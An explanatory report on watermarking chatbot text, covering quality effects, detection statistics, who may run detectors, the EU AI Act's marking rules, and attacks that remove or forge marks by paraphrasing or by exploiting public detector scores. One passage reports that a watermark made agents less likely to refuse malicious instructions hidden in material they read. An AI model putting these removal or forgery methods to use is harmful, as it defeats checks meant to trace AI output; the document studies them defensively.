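| Programs that passed their tests, with the watermark | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Programs that passed their tests, without it | 61.4% | 63.8% |

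Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts a text, so a large rise would suggest stranger writing. On Llama, changing the seed had more effect than adding the watermark. The judge, also a language model, rated most pairs as ties, and its small preference for marked text could easily be chance. All the prose results fell within limits the researchers set before the test. This is good evidence that the watermark does little harm to English prose, although a model may miss flaws that would bother a careful human reader.

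The results for code are less clear. On Gemma, the watermark made no measurable difference. On Llama, the share of programs that passed fell by 3.1 percentage points, and changing the seed had no comparable effect. Nemecek and colleagues describe the drop as at most three points, but that is only their best estimate. The 95% confidence interval excludes zero and extends slightly beyond five points, the limit they had set in advance, so the Llama test doesn't establish that marked and unmarked code are equally good.

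A distortion-free watermark shouldn't lower the pass rate when averaged over many keys. The drop on Llama was measured with only one key, which may have happened to do badly on these 364 problems, and another key might have raised the score. Repeated windows, which are common in code, could also have contributed. Running the same problems with 20 different keys would help to separate these two explanations.

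These numbers don't support the claim that a watermark inevitably damages code, though they don't rule out a small loss on some models. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. Today's leading models are much better programmers than either of these two, so they are probably more certain of each token. That would give the watermark fewer chances to damage their code, but it would also make the watermark even harder to detect. For most users, an undetectable watermark is more likely than damaged code, and it is mainly a problem for the provider.

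Watermarking may affect AI agents more than chatbots, because one different token can change a command. Lasso Security's *The Provenance Tax* reports tests of SynthID-Text on six models. The watermark changed how often the models called other software correctly and made them less likely to refuse malicious instructions hidden in the material they were reading. On some models, it changed behaviour more than adjusting the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choices are.

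Lasso sells security products for AI agents, so it has an interest in finding such risks. Changed behaviour isn't necessarily worse, since a new seed will also turn some successes into failures and vice versa. The weaker refusals are more worrying, and someone should repeat that test with many keys and seeds. Mistral, using a different watermark, found no significant difference on its own agent benchmarks.

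None of these tests shows how the watermark affects Claude's answers. Customers can't switch it off, so they can't compare answers with and without it. Anthropic could run the same programming problems both ways and publish the results. Nemecek and colleagues note that producing both sets of answers would only require changing a setting.

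## How to test a passage for a watermark, and what the result proves

Suppose Ana gets the museum's lighthouse history in an email and wants to know whether a chatbot wrote it. Someone who holds the provider's key can test the words alone, without access to the model. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues claimed this advantage for the green list from the start, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. TextSeal's simplest test is also quick. Sander and colleagues timed it at 0.007 milliseconds per token, so a 10,000-token report takes less than a tenth of a second.

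### From tokens to a score

The main watermarks all use the same four steps:

1. The software splits the passage into tokens in the same way as the model.
2. For each token, it combines the key with the preceding few tokens and recomputes the number that the key would have given that token during generation. It skips the first few tokens because it can't see the words that came before them.
3. It turns these numbers into a score. For the green list, the score is the count of green tokens. For Gumbel-max, it is the sum of −ln(1 − r), where r is the number of each token in the text. This averages 1 per token in unmarked text and more in marked text.
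4. It compares the score with a threshold, which the tester has chosen in advance to give an acceptable false-positive rate.

The software should count each combination of window and token only once. If the history mentions "the keeper of the old stone lighthouse" ten times, "lighthouse" gets the same number each time, so counting all ten would treat one coincidence as ten pieces of evidence.

Take a green-list watermark with half the vocabulary green, and suppose that 130 of the history's 200 tokens are green. Unmarked text would have about 100. The test measures the difference in standard deviations:

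z = (g − n/2) / (√n / 2),

where g is the number of green tokens and n is the total. Here z is 30 / 7.07 = 4.24. The exact p-value is about 0.000013, so only one unmarked passage in about 75,000 would score this high.

Whether 130 green tokens out of 200 count as a positive result depends on the threshold. The table shows the threshold for three false-positive rates. The last column assumes each token in marked text has a 65% chance of being green.

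| Maximum false-positive rate | Green tokens needed | Marked passages that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 117 | 98% |
| 0.1% | 123 | 87% |
| 0.001% | 131 | 47% |

Ana's passage meets the threshold for a false-positive rate of 1% or 0.1%, but is one token short of the threshold for 0.001%. A tester who wants fewer false positives has to miss more watermarked text or ask for longer passages.

These calculations assume that the numbers in unmarked text behave like independent random draws, which developers need to check on real writing. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors on a million unmarked texts at a nominal false-positive rate of 0.001%, which should produce about 10 false positives. Its own green-list detector produced 6, but an older variant called SelfHash produced 136. Sander and colleagues found that TextSeal's actual false-positive rate never exceeded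 the nominal one on a million Wikipedia passages. Mistral designed its detector's p-values to be conservative and backs its method's guarantees with machine-checked proofs.

Repeating a test on the same text doesn't guard against a false positive. The calculation has no randomness, so a student's own essay that happens to match the key will match every time.

### Short passages and mixed documents

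If Ana has only 40 tokens and 26 are green, the proportion is still 65%, but z falls to 6 / 3.16 = 1.90. About one unmarked passage in 25 would score at least as high, so the result wouldn't meet even the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. For fully marked text, z grows with the square root of the length, so doubling z takes four times as much text.

Adding unmarked text weakens the test much as shortening the passage does. Suppose the museum puts the 200 marked tokens into a page of 1,000 tokens, and a curator wrote the other 800. About 400 of the curator's tokens will be green by chance, making about 530 in total, compared with the 500 expected in unmarked text. This gives z = 30 / 15.8 = 1.90 again. The marked tokens are all still on the page, but the curator's tokens add enough random variation to hide the pattern.

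Ana could solve this by testing only the suspicious part, if she knew where it was. If she tests every part and reports the strongest result, she will get more false positives. With 20 separate paragraphs and a 1% false-positive rate for each, an unmarked document has an 18% chance of at least one false positive.

TextSeal's localised detection searches for the marked part of a text and corrects for the number of places it searches. It tests overlapping windows of different lengths, the shortest normally 50 tokens, which makes about 80 windows for the museum's page. It multiplies the best window's p-value by 80, then by 3 because it also tests the whole text and combinations of windows and keeps the best of the three results. If we applied this search to the green-list example and one window lined up with the marked passage, the corrected p-value would be about 0.003, compared with about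 0.03 from testing the whole page.

Sander and colleagues tried this with 400 marked tokens inside Wikipedia text. The test on the whole text stopped reaching a p-value of 0.01 once the document was longer than about 4,000 tokens. The localised search still gave a p-value below 0.0001 at 12,000 tokens, when only 3.3% of the text was marked. In an 8,000-token document, the search worked when the 400 tokens were in three pieces or fewer, but did much worse when they were split into five pieces of 80.

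### Published detection rates

The figures below are for unedited text. OpenAI's figures come from tests on psychology content. Rijo reports that detection rates for mathematics were "substantially lower". Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on prose from two open models. The TextSeal figure covers answers in five languages.

| Watermark | Length in tokens | False-positive rate | Marked texts detected |
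|---|---|---|---|
| textGrain (OpenAI) | 200 | 1% | About 80% |
| textGrain (OpenAI) | 400 | 1% | About 95% |
| Keyrings (Mistral) | 256 | 0.1% | 91–95% |
| SynthID-Text, public version | 200 | 1% | 39% |
| SynthID-Text, public version | 400 | 1% | 56–59% |
| TextSeal (Meta) | About 150 on average | 0.1% | 63% |
| VOW | 100 | 0.001% | 93.6% |
| VOW | 200 | 0.001% | 99.4% |

Readers can't use this table to rank the watermarks, because the models, subjects and settings all differ. VOW has the highest detection rates at the strictest threshold, but its strong green list distorts the text. In Luan and colleagues' tests, it raised perplexity from 5.10 to 6.71 and lowered the share of programming problems solved from 55% to 50%. For SynthID-Text, the TextSeal2 paper reports detecting 89% of 200-token answers at a 0.1% false-positive rate, while Nemecek and colleagues detected 39% even though they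 allowed a 1% false-positive rate. The two studies used different models and watermark settings, and Nemecek and colleagues used the simplest detector, which only averages the tournament values.

A better detector can find watermarks that a weaker one misses in the same text. TextSeal's detector can give more weight to tokens where several choices were plausible, using a small language model to estimate the entropy. This lowered the typical p-value from about one in 63,000 to one in 1.6 million. Mistral reports that its detector, TextOrca, finds more of TextSeal's marked texts than TextSeal's official detector does. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that, as passages get longer, OpenAI's published test for textGrain, a simple sum of token scores, misses more marked text than the best possible test would. Providers could therefore improve detection even for text they have already marked.

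### How many flags are wrong

The share of flags that are wrong depends on how much of the tested text carries the mark, as well as on the false-positive rate, so a rate of 1% doesn't mean that 1% of flags are wrong. Suppose a university tests 10,000 essays with a detector that finds 93% of marked texts.

| Marked essays | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
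|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 0.1% | 930 | 9 | 99% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 1% | 930 | 90 | 91% |
| 100 (1%) | 0.1% | 93 | 10 | 90% |
| 100 (1%) | 1% | 93 | 99 | 48% |

In the last case, a flagged essay is slightly more likely to be unmarked than marked, even though the same detector's flags were correct 91% of the time when marked essays were more common. A university that screens everyone should therefore use a much stricter threshold than 1%. If it tests only essays that already look suspicious for other reasons, a larger share will probably be marked, so a flag will be more reliable.

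Checking for several providers' watermarks raises the risk of a false positive. If the university runs five detectors, each with a 1% false-positive rate, an essay that a student wrote alone has a 4.9% chance of being flagged at least once. To keep that chance near 1%, the university would have to set each detector's false-positive rate to about 0.2%.

### What a positive result leaves open

A marked text may be Claude's translation or summary of someone else's work, as Anthropic acknowledges. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objects that the mark even flags text Claude only proofread. This is a fair criticism of what the mark can mean, but light proofreading will rarely produce a detectable mark.

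The score doesn't measure how much of a document came from the model either. A short marked passage and a long mixed page can get the same score, as in the two examples with z = 1.90. Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* warns that its detector may flag an entire document when only part of it is AI-generated. A journalist who quotes three paragraphs from a chatbot to criticise them could have the whole article flagged.

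A positive result also doesn't prove that the wording is unchanged since the model produced it. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) proposes adding a second watermark to detect changes. This watermark depends on a long stretch of preceding characters, so it breaks easily when someone edits the text, while the ordinary watermark survives the same edit. If a detector finds only the ordinary watermark, someone has probably changed the text.

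The result also doesn't identify who used the model. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds a watermark, not the user, prompt or conversation. If a student hands in a watermarked essay, the test can't show whether the student, a friend or a paid tutor typed the prompt.

### Why a negative result doesn't show human writing

Much AI text has no watermark. OpenAI adds one to ChatGPT's text by default only for eligible users in the EU, and developers who use its models through the API have to switch it on. Mistral always marks the output of its chat product, Vibe, but marking is off by default in its API. Claude's watermark applies worldwide, but several older models, including Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, may not mark text reliably if a developer changes settings such as the temperature.

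Marked text can still test negative if it is short, predictable, mixed with other writing or reworded. It will also normally test negative if the tester uses another provider's key. Companies that run Mistral's models on their own computers set their own keys, so Mistral's detector probably can't find the watermark in their text.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, but only 100 of these carry the watermark that a school can test for. If the detector flags 93 of those, 207 AI-written essays remain among the roughly 900 that it doesn't flag. A negative result therefore lowers the chance that an essay is AI-written only from 30% to 23%.

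When a test finds no watermark, the report should say "no watermark found", not "written by a human". Google's public detector for SynthID-Text also returns "uncertain" for scores between its two thresholds, which is more accurate than forcing a borderline passage into one of two categories.

### Non-native speakers and disabled writers

In 2024, OpenAI had built a text watermark but not released it. One of its concerns was that detection could unfairly affect non-native English speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their writing, The Decoder reported.

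Style detectors are more likely to flag non-native speakers' own writing because a limited vocabulary looks predictable. Nemecek and colleagues point out that this finding doesn't carry over directly to watermarks, since a watermark detector checks for a key rather than a style. If a Brazilian student writes an essay in English without AI, a well-calibrated watermark detector should be no more likely to flag it than a native speaker's essay.

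The stronger objection is that even correct flags can be unfair. If the Brazilian student writes an essay in Portuguese and has Claude translate it, the whole English text carries the mark. A native speaker who rewords an entire argument from Claude hands in an unmarked essay, even though Claude contributed more of the thinking. Disabled writers face the same problem. Someone who finds typing painful might dictate rough notes for a chatbot to turn into sentences, and someone with dyslexia might ask it to rewrite a draft. A school that treats every mark as misconduct will punish these students for using help they need.

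In these cases the detector is right and the school's rule is at fault, but that doesn't help a student whose school buys the detector and keeps the rule. The school could remove most of the objection by letting students declare their use of AI, permitting translation and assistive tools, and asking about drafts before accusing anyone.

In tests across 11 languages, both the quality of watermarked text and the chance of detecting it varied by language. Nemecek and colleagues found no provider that had published its results by language or group of users, so nobody outside the companies knows how large the differences are in practice.

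### Who can run the test

Each provider's detector finds only that provider's watermark, and the three companies have made different choices about access:

- **Anthropic** offers detection in a private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply. So can some companies that need to check their own Claude output. Anthropic plans to widen access over time.
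- **OpenAI** accepts applications from researchers and expert organisations and decides case by case. It has kept the detector off the public web because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives.
- **Mistral** opened a public verification page on 2 December, alongside a detection API.

When access to a test is restricted, the person with the most at stake may be unable to run it. A university can apply to Anthropic for access, but a student it accuses can't independently repeat the test. Mistral's page lets anyone, including the student, check for text from Mistral's own models. Anyone can also estimate the page's error rates by pasting in text they wrote themselves and text they know a Mistral model produced.

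### What a public detector gives away

Providers worry that attackers will use a public detector to remove or forge watermarks. The danger depends on how much the detector reveals. If it returns a score for every token, a forger can replace low-scoring words in a human-written text with high-scoring ones until the text appears watermarked. An overall p-value is nearly as revealing, because the forger can remove one word and see how much the p-value changes.

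*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) measured this risk on 1,000 texts. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against ordinary Gumbel-max with one key, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| What the detector returns | Mark removed by rewriting the text | Mark removed by changing 10% of words | Mark forged by changing 10% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
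| Nothing (no public detector) | 70.4% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Only yes or no | 81.4% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| A score for every token | 99.9% | 72.2% | 56.3% |

A yes-or-no detector therefore added little to the risk. Attackers mainly used it to see when they could stop rewriting, so they changed the text less. A provider could slow them down by limiting queries. These results support keeping token scores and p-values private, but they are weak grounds for denying the public a yes-or-no answer.

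Milis and colleagues also tested a scheme in which the provider publishes one key and keeps a second one secret. The model switches randomly between the two keys, as in TextSeal, so both signals should be about equally strong in text from the model. A forger can strengthen only the public key's signal, so a large difference between the two suggests tampering.

Up to 45% of forgeries made by word replacement still passed the provider's check when attackers knew about it and could see the public scores. Splitting the signal also weakens detection. In a simple test, someone with only the public key would need about four times as much text as with a one-key watermark.

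People may be able to run a test without being able to trust a positive result. *DHMark* (2026) distinguishes public detection, in which anyone can run the test, from public verifiability, in which only an authorised issuer can create a mark that passes. One way to make a mark verifiable is to hide a digital signature in the choice of words, so that anyone can check it with a public key. When Luan and colleagues tested such a scheme, the signature needed about 1,000 tokens and the marked model solved none of the programming problems, so this version isn't ready for a chatbot.

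### Testing a text without showing it to the provider

A hospital might want to know whether AI wrote parts of its internal reports, but it can't paste patients' details into a provider's website. Luan and colleagues designed VOW for this kind of audit:

1. The provider publishes a signed record that fixes the detector's rules and commits it to one secret key.
2. The hospital's software turns each combination of a token and its preceding words into a mathematical value h. It disguises h by raising it to a random power r and sends only the result.
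3. The provider raises the disguised value to its secret power k and returns it, with a proof that it used the key it committed to.
4. The hospital removes r, which leaves h to the power k. This value shows whether the token is green, so the hospital can count the green tokens and run the test itself.

The provider learns how many combinations the hospital checked but not what the text says. It can refuse to answer, but it can't get the hospital to accept a false result. If the hospital keeps the exchange as evidence, a court could later repeat the check from the text and the records, without the secret key or the provider's help.

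VOW protects the audit, but it makes forgery easy for anyone allowed to use it, because they learn the colour of every token they ask about. A forger can have another model suggest the two most likely next tokens at each step, then pick a green one if either is green. About 75% of the tokens will then be green, or 150 out of 200, while VOW's strictest tested threshold requires only 131. Forging those 200 tokens takes about 300 queries. An organisation checking its own files has no reason to forge a watermark, so VOW suits that use better than a public website.

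### Assurances that outsiders can't check

Nemecek and colleagues argue that the main failure in text watermarking is that outsiders can't verify what providers say about it. They sort the disputed claims by the evidence needed to settle them. Anyone can look for hidden characters in Claude's answers or check whether the watermark uses extra tokens, and the results have supported Anthropic's claims. Measuring how often Claude's detector flags human writing that Claude lightly edited would require the company's cooperation. The hardest question to settle is whether the watermark can identify customers, because that depends on how the company assigns its keys.

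If each customer did have a separate key, the provider could trace even a short leaked text to its source. When 65% of the tokens are green, detecting the watermark with one key at a 1% false-positive rate typically takes about 60 tokens. Searching a million customers' keys with the same overall risk of a false match would require a p-value of 0.00000001 for each key. That takes about 350 tokens, no more than a one-page letter.

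Anthropic denies that its watermark can identify anyone. An outside test could probably reveal whether it uses a separate key for each account, although Nemecek and colleagues think none could. Two people with separate accounts could have Claude continue "The weather today was cold and" thousands of times and count how often each account gets "grey". The rates should be similar if the accounts share a key and different if they don't. Repeating the test with other sentences would make a coincidence unlikely.

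But even a clear match would cover only the accounts tested. The company could still give separate keys to a few customers it wanted to watch, or change its practice the next day. Nemecek and colleagues are therefore right that a general assurance needs an independent auditor who can inspect the keys. They also call for three things no single company can supply: a shared testing protocol, a common way to query different providers' detectors, and a way to dispute a result without relying on the provider alone.

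They also want providers to release detectors that report scores. Giving everyone access to those scores would conflict with Milis and colleagues' findings, but providers could give scores to accredited researchers and a yes-or-no answer to the public.

Han and Hashimoto (2026) argue in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* that people who feel watched will paraphrase their text to remove the mark, which makes the watermark less useful for everyone. Their method therefore gives up identifying individual texts. It borrows from surveys on subjects such as drug use, in which each person adds some randomness to their answer so that researchers can estimate the total without being sure what any one person did.

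In Han and Hashimoto's watermark, the key determines whether each complete answer is green or red. The software accepts every green answer but only some red ones, generating a new answer each time it rejects one. At one privacy setting, it accepts 37% of red answers, so about 73% of the model's final answers are green, compared with 50% of other texts. If 56% of a large batch of essays is green, then about (56 − 50) / (73 − 50), or 26%, came from the model. Their estimates at this setting were typically within about 4 percentage points of the truth. The model wrote about 1.5 answers for each one it delivered.

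Ana would learn very little about her email from a green label, since half of all unmarked texts are green too. A university could use the method to learn how common AI-written essays are without exposing any student, but a provider that has to make each text detectable would still need an ordinary watermark.

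## How text marks hold up under editing, translation and forgery

Suppose the museum's curator gets the lighthouse history from a chatbot and edits it before publishing. Every changed word weakens the watermark. If the curator replaces "tall" with "slender", the detector loses the evidence from "tall" and instead computes a number for "slender", which the model didn't choose. The change also spoils the numbers for the next few words, because their windows include the new word.

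A token therefore counts as evidence only if nobody has changed it or any token in its window. If someone replaces a random share e of the tokens and the window is L tokens long, the share that still counts is about

(1 − e)^(L + 1).

Sander and colleagues use this formula in the TextSeal2 paper. With a three-token window, replacing 10% of the tokens leaves about 66% of the evidence, and replacing 20% leaves 41%. With a four-token window, the figures are 59% and 33%.

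In the green-list example, 130 of 200 tokens were green, 30 more than expected by chance. With a three-token window, changing 10% of the tokens cuts that excess to about 20. The remaining 120 or so green tokens are enough to detect the watermark at a 1% false-positive rate but not at 0.1%. Changing 20% leaves about 112, which meets neither threshold. To reach the original z-score, the passage would have to be 2.3 times as long after a 10% change and six times as long after a 20% change.

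The formula assumes the changes are scattered. If the curator rewrites one 20-token sentence in the middle of the history, only those tokens and the three after them lose their evidence, so 88% of the evidence remains. Tests that replace random tokens probably overstate the damage from this kind of editing.

### What the tests found

Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* that calling a watermark robust means little without specifying what happened to the text before detection. The most detailed recent figures come from Sander and colleagues, who tested 1,000 answers of 200 tokens from the model Qwen3.5-9B at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They either replaced random tokens or had a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, paraphrase the whole answer.

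| Watermark | Unedited | 10% of tokens replaced | 20% of tokens replaced | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextSeal | 82% | 46% | 16% | 3% |
| textGrain (Meta's version) | 91% | 63% | 24% | 5% |
| TextSeal2 | 92% | 64% | 27% | 6% |
| TextSeal2, stronger setting | 94% | 71% | 31% | 7% |

In a related test with 5% of tokens replaced, TextSeal2's detection rate was 83%. A few corrections therefore do little harm to detection, but replacing 10% of tokens hides the mark in about a third of the answers the detector would otherwise have recognised.

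OpenAI's October tests of textGrain also found that editing weakens detection. Rijo reports that, at a target false-positive rate of 1%, the detection rate dropped to 17% after 25% of the words were changed. The rates for unedited psychology passages were 80% to 95%, depending on length. The detector missed most of the edited text even though OpenAI's threshold was ten times more lenient than Meta's.

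In Milis and colleagues' tests of plain Gumbel-max, by contrast, changing 10% of the words removed the mark from only 1.5% of texts. Restoring variety, as the newer systems do, seems to make the mark somewhat less resistant to editing. The two TextSeal2 rows in the table fit this explanation, since the stronger setting keeps more of its detections after editing but allows less variety.

A mark's survival also depends on how much choice the model had when picking each token. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee treat editing, paraphrasing and mixing with human writing as replacing marked tokens with tokens unrelated to the key, and calculate how many marked tokens must survive for any test to detect the mark. When the model has plenty of choice, this number grows with the square root of the text's length, so a 10,000-token text needs around 100 surviving tokens with either textGrain or Gumbel-max.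 If the most likely token has a probability of 90% at each step, the same text needs about 1,000 with textGrain using a fixed number of columns, and about 300 with Gumbel-max. These figures ignore constant factors, so they show how the two methods compare but not how many tokens a real detector needs. The difference should matter most for heavily edited code and other predictable text.

### Does paraphrasing erase the mark?

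Older research seems more encouraging. In 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and specialised paraphrasing models reword watermarked text. When a reworded watermarked text was paired with an unmarked one, both 200 tokens long, the watermarked text got the higher detection score in more than 85% of pairs.

That result is compatible with Meta's much lower figures. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts form two bell curves of equal width, a detection score of 0.85 means the detector recognises about 19% of marked texts at a 1% false-positive rate, and only about 5% at 0.1%. A detector can therefore rank most pairs of marked and unmarked texts correctly and still miss most marked texts at a threshold strict enough for accusing someone.

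However, paraphrasing doesn't remove every trace of the mark. If it did, only about 0.1% of the paraphrased answers in Meta's test would have been positive, but the rate for textGrain was 50 times as high. If every answer kept an equally weak trace, a detector that combined nine answers (1,800 tokens) would recognise the mark almost 90% of the time. This estimate is probably optimistic, because most of the detections could come from a few answers that the paraphrasing model barely changed. Still, Adobe Experience League's *The AI watermark paradox* similarly notes that paraphrasing diluted the signal in the 2023 research, and that confident detection sometimes required considerably more text.

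People often reword text without wanting to hide anything. In Adobe's example, someone asks a second model to rewrite a passage in the company's editorial style. The museum might do this with everything it publishes and remove most of the watermarks without knowing they were there.

Watermarks that work on whole sentences tolerate rewording better. Phan and colleagues describe methods in which the software generates several candidate sentences and keeps one whose meaning falls in a favoured category. Replacing a word with a synonym usually leaves the sentence in the same category. These methods slow down every answer because the provider has to generate sentences it will throw away and run another model to compare meanings.

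### Translation

If a person translates the lighthouse history into Portuguese, only names, dates and a few other tokens stay the same, so the detection rate should fall almost to the false-positive rate. Rijo reports that textGrain's pattern mostly disappears when someone translates or rewords the text. According to Nemecek and colleagues, Google has acknowledged that translation and paraphrase also weaken SynthID-Text.

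OpenAI already knew about this problem in 2024, when it described an earlier watermark that it hadn't released. BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool* quotes the company calling that watermark effective against "localized tampering, such as paraphrasing", but less robust against translation or rewording by another model. OpenAI evidently meant small, local changes by "paraphrasing", whereas Meta's test reworded the whole answer. A buyer told that a watermark survives paraphrasing therefore needs to know how much of the text changed.

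Translating or rewording a text may also give it a new mark. If the curator asks Claude to translate a history that ChatGPT wrote, Claude's watermark replaces OpenAI's, and a test with Anthropic's key won't show that ChatGPT wrote the original.

### Forging a mark by changing a real text

Suppose someone takes the 200-token history and adds a 20-token sentence claiming that the lighthouse is about to collapse. About 10 of the new tokens will be green by chance, bringing the total to 140 green tokens out of 220. The score falls only from 4.24 to 4.05, so the detector still finds the watermark easily. This result is correct, because the provider's model wrote most of the passage, but a reader could take it as proof that the model also wrote the claim about the collapse.

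Dang, Lai and colleagues (2025) warn in *SoK* that a provider's reputation may suffer if a forged mark leads people to attribute harmful text to it. Forged marks could also hurt other people. For example, a witness's genuine statement might lose credibility if someone made it look like a chatbot's work.

Producing an entirely new text that passes the test is harder. According to Dang and colleagues, such attacks work only against certain watermarks and typically require many queries to the model. Keeping the detector private makes them harder still, but it doesn't stop someone from adding the false sentence to the lighthouse history, because that requires no knowledge of the key.

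A detector could try to warn readers that a text has changed. Sander and colleagues tested a version of TextSeal2 that merges six keys with windows of different lengths. Scattered edits damage the longer windows most, so comparing the keys gives an estimate of how much someone has edited the text, without needing the original. When 12% of tokens were replaced, the estimate from 1,000 answers combined was 11.7%, but the typical estimate from a single answer was only about 6%. The longer windows also made the watermark more fragile. At that level of editing, the detector recognised 33% of 200-token answers, compared with 58% for the ordinary version. The method looks for scattered edits, so it might well miss a single added sentence.

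### Why resisting edits makes forgery easier

A signature is valid for only one exact version of a text, whereas a watermark also remains valid for many edited versions, some of which may be false. Making the watermark tolerate fewer edits wouldn't solve this, because the number of changed words has little to do with how much the meaning changes. Adding "not" to "The lighthouse is safe" reverses its meaning, while copy-editing may change twenty words without affecting the meaning.

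The trade-off between marks that survive editing and marks that nobody can forge is central to Puccetti's study for the European Commission. The study concludes that existing methods come close to meeting each of the EU's requirements separately, but none meets all of them. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) also found no approach that satisfied all four criteria it took from the AI Act.

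The same trade-off exists among watermarks. Nemecek and colleagues describe a variant of the green list that uses one fixed list instead of making a new one for each window. Changing a word then affects only that word's evidence, so replacing 20% of the tokens leaves 80% of the evidence rather than 41%. But an attacker can work out a fixed list more easily.

### Do two marks solve the problem?

OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* says the signed records and watermarks in the company's images and audio reinforce each other, because the record carries the details and the watermark can preserve a signal if the record is lost. Puccetti is less optimistic about text, because someone can remove the signed record and then alter the words.

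Suppose the provider gives the museum a history of the museum as a signed file, with a watermark in the text. The table shows what a checker would normally find afterwards if the passage is long enough to test.

| What happened to the text | Signed record | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changed the file | Valid | Found |
| Someone added a false sentence but left the record in the file | Invalid | Found |
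| A visitor copied the text accurately into an email | Missing | Found |
| Someone copied the text and added a false sentence | Missing | Found |
| Another, unmarked model reworded the text | Missing | Rarely found |

An accurate copy and a falsified copy give the same result, so Puccetti's finding holds for any text that people copy out of its file. The watermark can still show that an accurate copy came from the provider's model when the record is missing, and the signature exposes a forger who leaves the old record in place. OpenAI is therefore right that the marks complement each other when one is lost by accident.

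As with photographs, a missing record is a useful warning only where genuine texts always have one. For example, the museum could announce that it publishes safety notices only as signed PDFs, so readers could reject any notice without a valid signature. This protection against forgery comes entirely from the signature, and it helps only readers who know the rule and have the file. For chatbot text in general, the same rule would reject every accurate copy pasted into an email, because the copy has no signature.

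If the museum kept the signed original, it could show in a dispute that the sentence about the collapse wasn't in the version it received. The provider would find it harder to prove that its model never wrote the sentence, since the model might have produced it in another answer. To rule that out, the provider would need a record of every answer, which would raise privacy problems.

### "Trivially removable" and "inescapable"

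Critics make two opposite complaints about text watermarks. The first is that they are useless because anyone can remove them. Sean Goedecke calls removal trivial in a blog post and argues that even a relatively weak model can do it by rewording the text. Meta's results largely support him, since a small model reduced textGrain's detection rate from 91% to 5%.

Dang and colleagues warn, however, that rewording can subtly change a text's meaning and lower its quality. This matters a great deal for a contract but very little for a fake product review. The drawback helps a provider only if the people it wants to catch care about quality.

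The same test results contradict the other complaint, that nobody can escape the watermark. Anthropic says that a complete rewrite removes Claude's mark. Nemecek and colleagues argue that the two complaints can't both be true and that the evidence refutes both, because watermarks survive light editing but not a full paraphrase.

The watermark can survive light edits, but it isn't permanent or hard to remove, since a chatbot can rewrite the whole text in seconds. Complaints that the mark is too easy to remove and that it is too hard to remove are easier to reconcile if they are about different people. Someone who tries to remove it usually can, while someone who corrects a few words in Claude's draft will often keep it without realising.

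Uncertainty about what works has already created demand for tools that remove marks. Nemecek and colleagues report that one such tool on the code-sharing site GitHub received more than 10,000 stars within a week of Anthropic's announcement, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. Its users may wrongly believe that their text no longer carries a mark.

Anthropic's assurance that its watermark survives light editing is plausible for long passages, but it should specify how much editing counts as light. In Meta's tests on 200-token passages, detection results differed considerably between replacing 5% and 10% of the tokens. Those tests didn't include Claude, so only editing tests on Anthropic's detector could show how much editing its watermark survives.

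### When the mark has to withstand a determined person

Srinivasan suggests that a realistic goal is to make evasion harder, so that watermarks identify most AI-generated content from popular models, but accepts that they will be of limited use in high-stakes settings. Whether a watermark suits a particular use depends mainly on who would gain from removing or forging it.

Sometimes nobody is trying to remove the mark. A company might want to know which of its internal reports contain chatbot text, or an AI developer might want to keep machine-written pages out of its training data. The mark then only has to survive copying, reformatting and small corrections. Even a weak signal can help a developer tell whether a large collection contains one model's output. Phan and colleagues point out that evidence from many texts can add up, provided the texts are sufficiently independent and the test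 accounts for duplicates. The main risk in these cases is routine rewriting by another model, so the company should test for the mark before that step.

Students who hand in a chatbot's essay have a reason to remove the mark. Suppose 100 students submit 200-token answers written by a marked model, 60 unedited and 40 paraphrased by another model. At the rates in Meta's textGrain test, the detector would flag about 55 of the unedited answers and 2 of the paraphrased ones, so most of the students it caught would be those who hadn't tried to hide their use of the model. An organised propaganda campaign would probably paraphrase everything, and a detector that checked its posts one at a time would then miss about 95% of them.

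Forgery is a greater danger than removal when a mark could be used to blame someone. If a newspaper receives a watermarked passage containing a defamatory claim, the detector's result doesn't justify reporting that the provider's model made the claim. The newspaper would need the original conversation or a signed copy. A signature is also better for a museum's safety notices, because the museum has good reason to keep the record attached and wants the check to fail if anyone changes a word.

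## What the law requires to be marked

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 and creates two marking duties. Under Article 50(2), a company that develops and supplies an AI system such as a chatbot (the provider) must mark the system's output, including text, so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Under Article 50(4), whoever uses the system (the deployer) must add a label that people can see or hear to certain kinds of AI content.

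Article 50 is short, and two longer documents explain how to comply with it. Independent experts wrote the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which companies can choose to sign. The other document is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which isn't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. The European Commission (2026) approved the guidelines as a draft on 20 July and postponed formal adoption until every translation was ready.

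### Who has to mark and who has to label

A company is a provider if it puts an AI system on the EU market under its own name, wherever it is based and whether or not it charges. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system for professional purposes. A student who uses a chatbot to write homework is therefore not a deployer and does not have to label the text, but the chatbot's provider still has to mark it.

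A social media site that only distributes other people's content is neither a provider nor a deployer. The Commission encourages such sites to preserve marks, but Article 50 doesn't require them to, so a site that strips the signed record from an uploaded picture isn't violating the article.

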